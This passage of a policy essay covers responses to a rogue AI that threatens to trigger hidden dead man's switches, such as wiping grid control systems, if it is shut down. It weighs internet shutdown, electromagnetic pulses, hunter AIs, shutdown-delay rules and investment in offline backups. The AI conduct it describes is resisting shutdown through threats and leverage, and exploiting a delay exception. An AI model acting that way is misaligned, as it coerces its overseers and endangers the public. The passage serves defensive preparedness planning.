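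Another option is to shut down the internet by interfering with the systems that direct its traffic or by disconnecting important equipment. The shutdown probably wouldn't be complete, because the internet has so many alternative routes, but it would still disrupt essential services. The last option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer considers this more targeted but speculative, and warns that people could lose control of these programs as well.

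Shutting down the internet would be especially dangerous if the AI had many dead man's switches, because it could trigger them all at once by interrupting their signals. An electromagnetic pulse might do the same, unless it also destroyed the machines that held the code. Measures this destructive make no sense against a threat of $2 billion in damage. Vermeer's condition for using the pulse is that it would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to respond.

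#### Choosing the response before the crisis

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. For an AI that is working against its operators, he recommends deliberate, authorised steps that become more severe as necessary. A retaliation threat belongs in the second group. A developer with an automatic shutdown system needs a way for responders to delay the shutdown while they check for a dead man's switch. But any AI that learned about this exception could make a threat to delay its shutdown, so the developer should set a short time limit and let only a few people extend it.

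Officials would also have to establish which AI, if any, was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US national security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and they needed to identify the source to choose an international response. If the grid failed two days after a shutdown, officials would naturally suspect the AI's trigger, but a hostile state that knew about the threat could have chosen that moment for its own attack.

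### Making it cheaper to disbelieve the AI

The operator can prepare for a real trigger without deciding whether it believes in this one. Suppose it spends $20 million on offline copies of its control systems and on training crews to run substations by hand. If these preparations reduce the damage from a wipe to $400 million, the threshold for a full rebuild rises from 5% to 25%. The costs of the three approaches, at a 10% probability, are then:

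| Response | Cost paid in advance | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the threat without preparing | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Rebuild everything, if the rebuild always works | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Prepare, then ignore the threat | $20 million | $40 million | $60 million |

The advantage grows if more threats follow, because the operator won't have to buy the same preparations again. It must still keep the copies current and the crews trained. The preparations would also reduce the damage from a trigger no AI had announced, or from an ordinary criminal who wiped the same machines.

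Preparation also makes bluffing less attractive. An AI can expect to gain little by threatening a blackout that crews could end within hours. Gruetzemacher thinks that in much larger emergencies, resilience would similarly make a hostile AI less certain that its plans would succeed. He also expects leaders to be more willing to order drastic shutdowns if they know that society can cope, and he gives priority to food, medicine and backup power. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also call for preparation before such an incident. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wants resilience and risk management to be core parts of national AI strategy.

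Backups can restore wiped software, but they can't repair a transformer that the code has physically damaged or make published secrets private again. Running the grid by hand requires enough trained people to reach every important substation, and they may not be able to keep it up for weeks. If the AI threatens several kinds of damage, the operator should estimate each one separately and rebuild or disconnect the systems that it couldn't restore after an attack.

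The operator also needs to know that its preparations work. In 1994 more than 800 people from NEST, the FBI and other agencies found and disarmed two mock nuclear devices in New Orleans in an exercise called Mirage Gold. It looked like a success until Charles Beers, the Energy Department official in charge of NEST, complained that the organisers had rigged it. Someone had leaked the location of a fake bomb, and NEST's equipment was in position before the exercise began.

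A grid operator could fool itself in the same way by telling its crews which control system they would restore, and when. It would learn more by choosing a few systems at random, giving no notice, and having the crews rebuild isolated copies from offline backups alone. If they took three days instead of the planned eight hours, the operator should raise its damage estimate and recalculate the threshold before it has to decide how to respond to an AI's threat.
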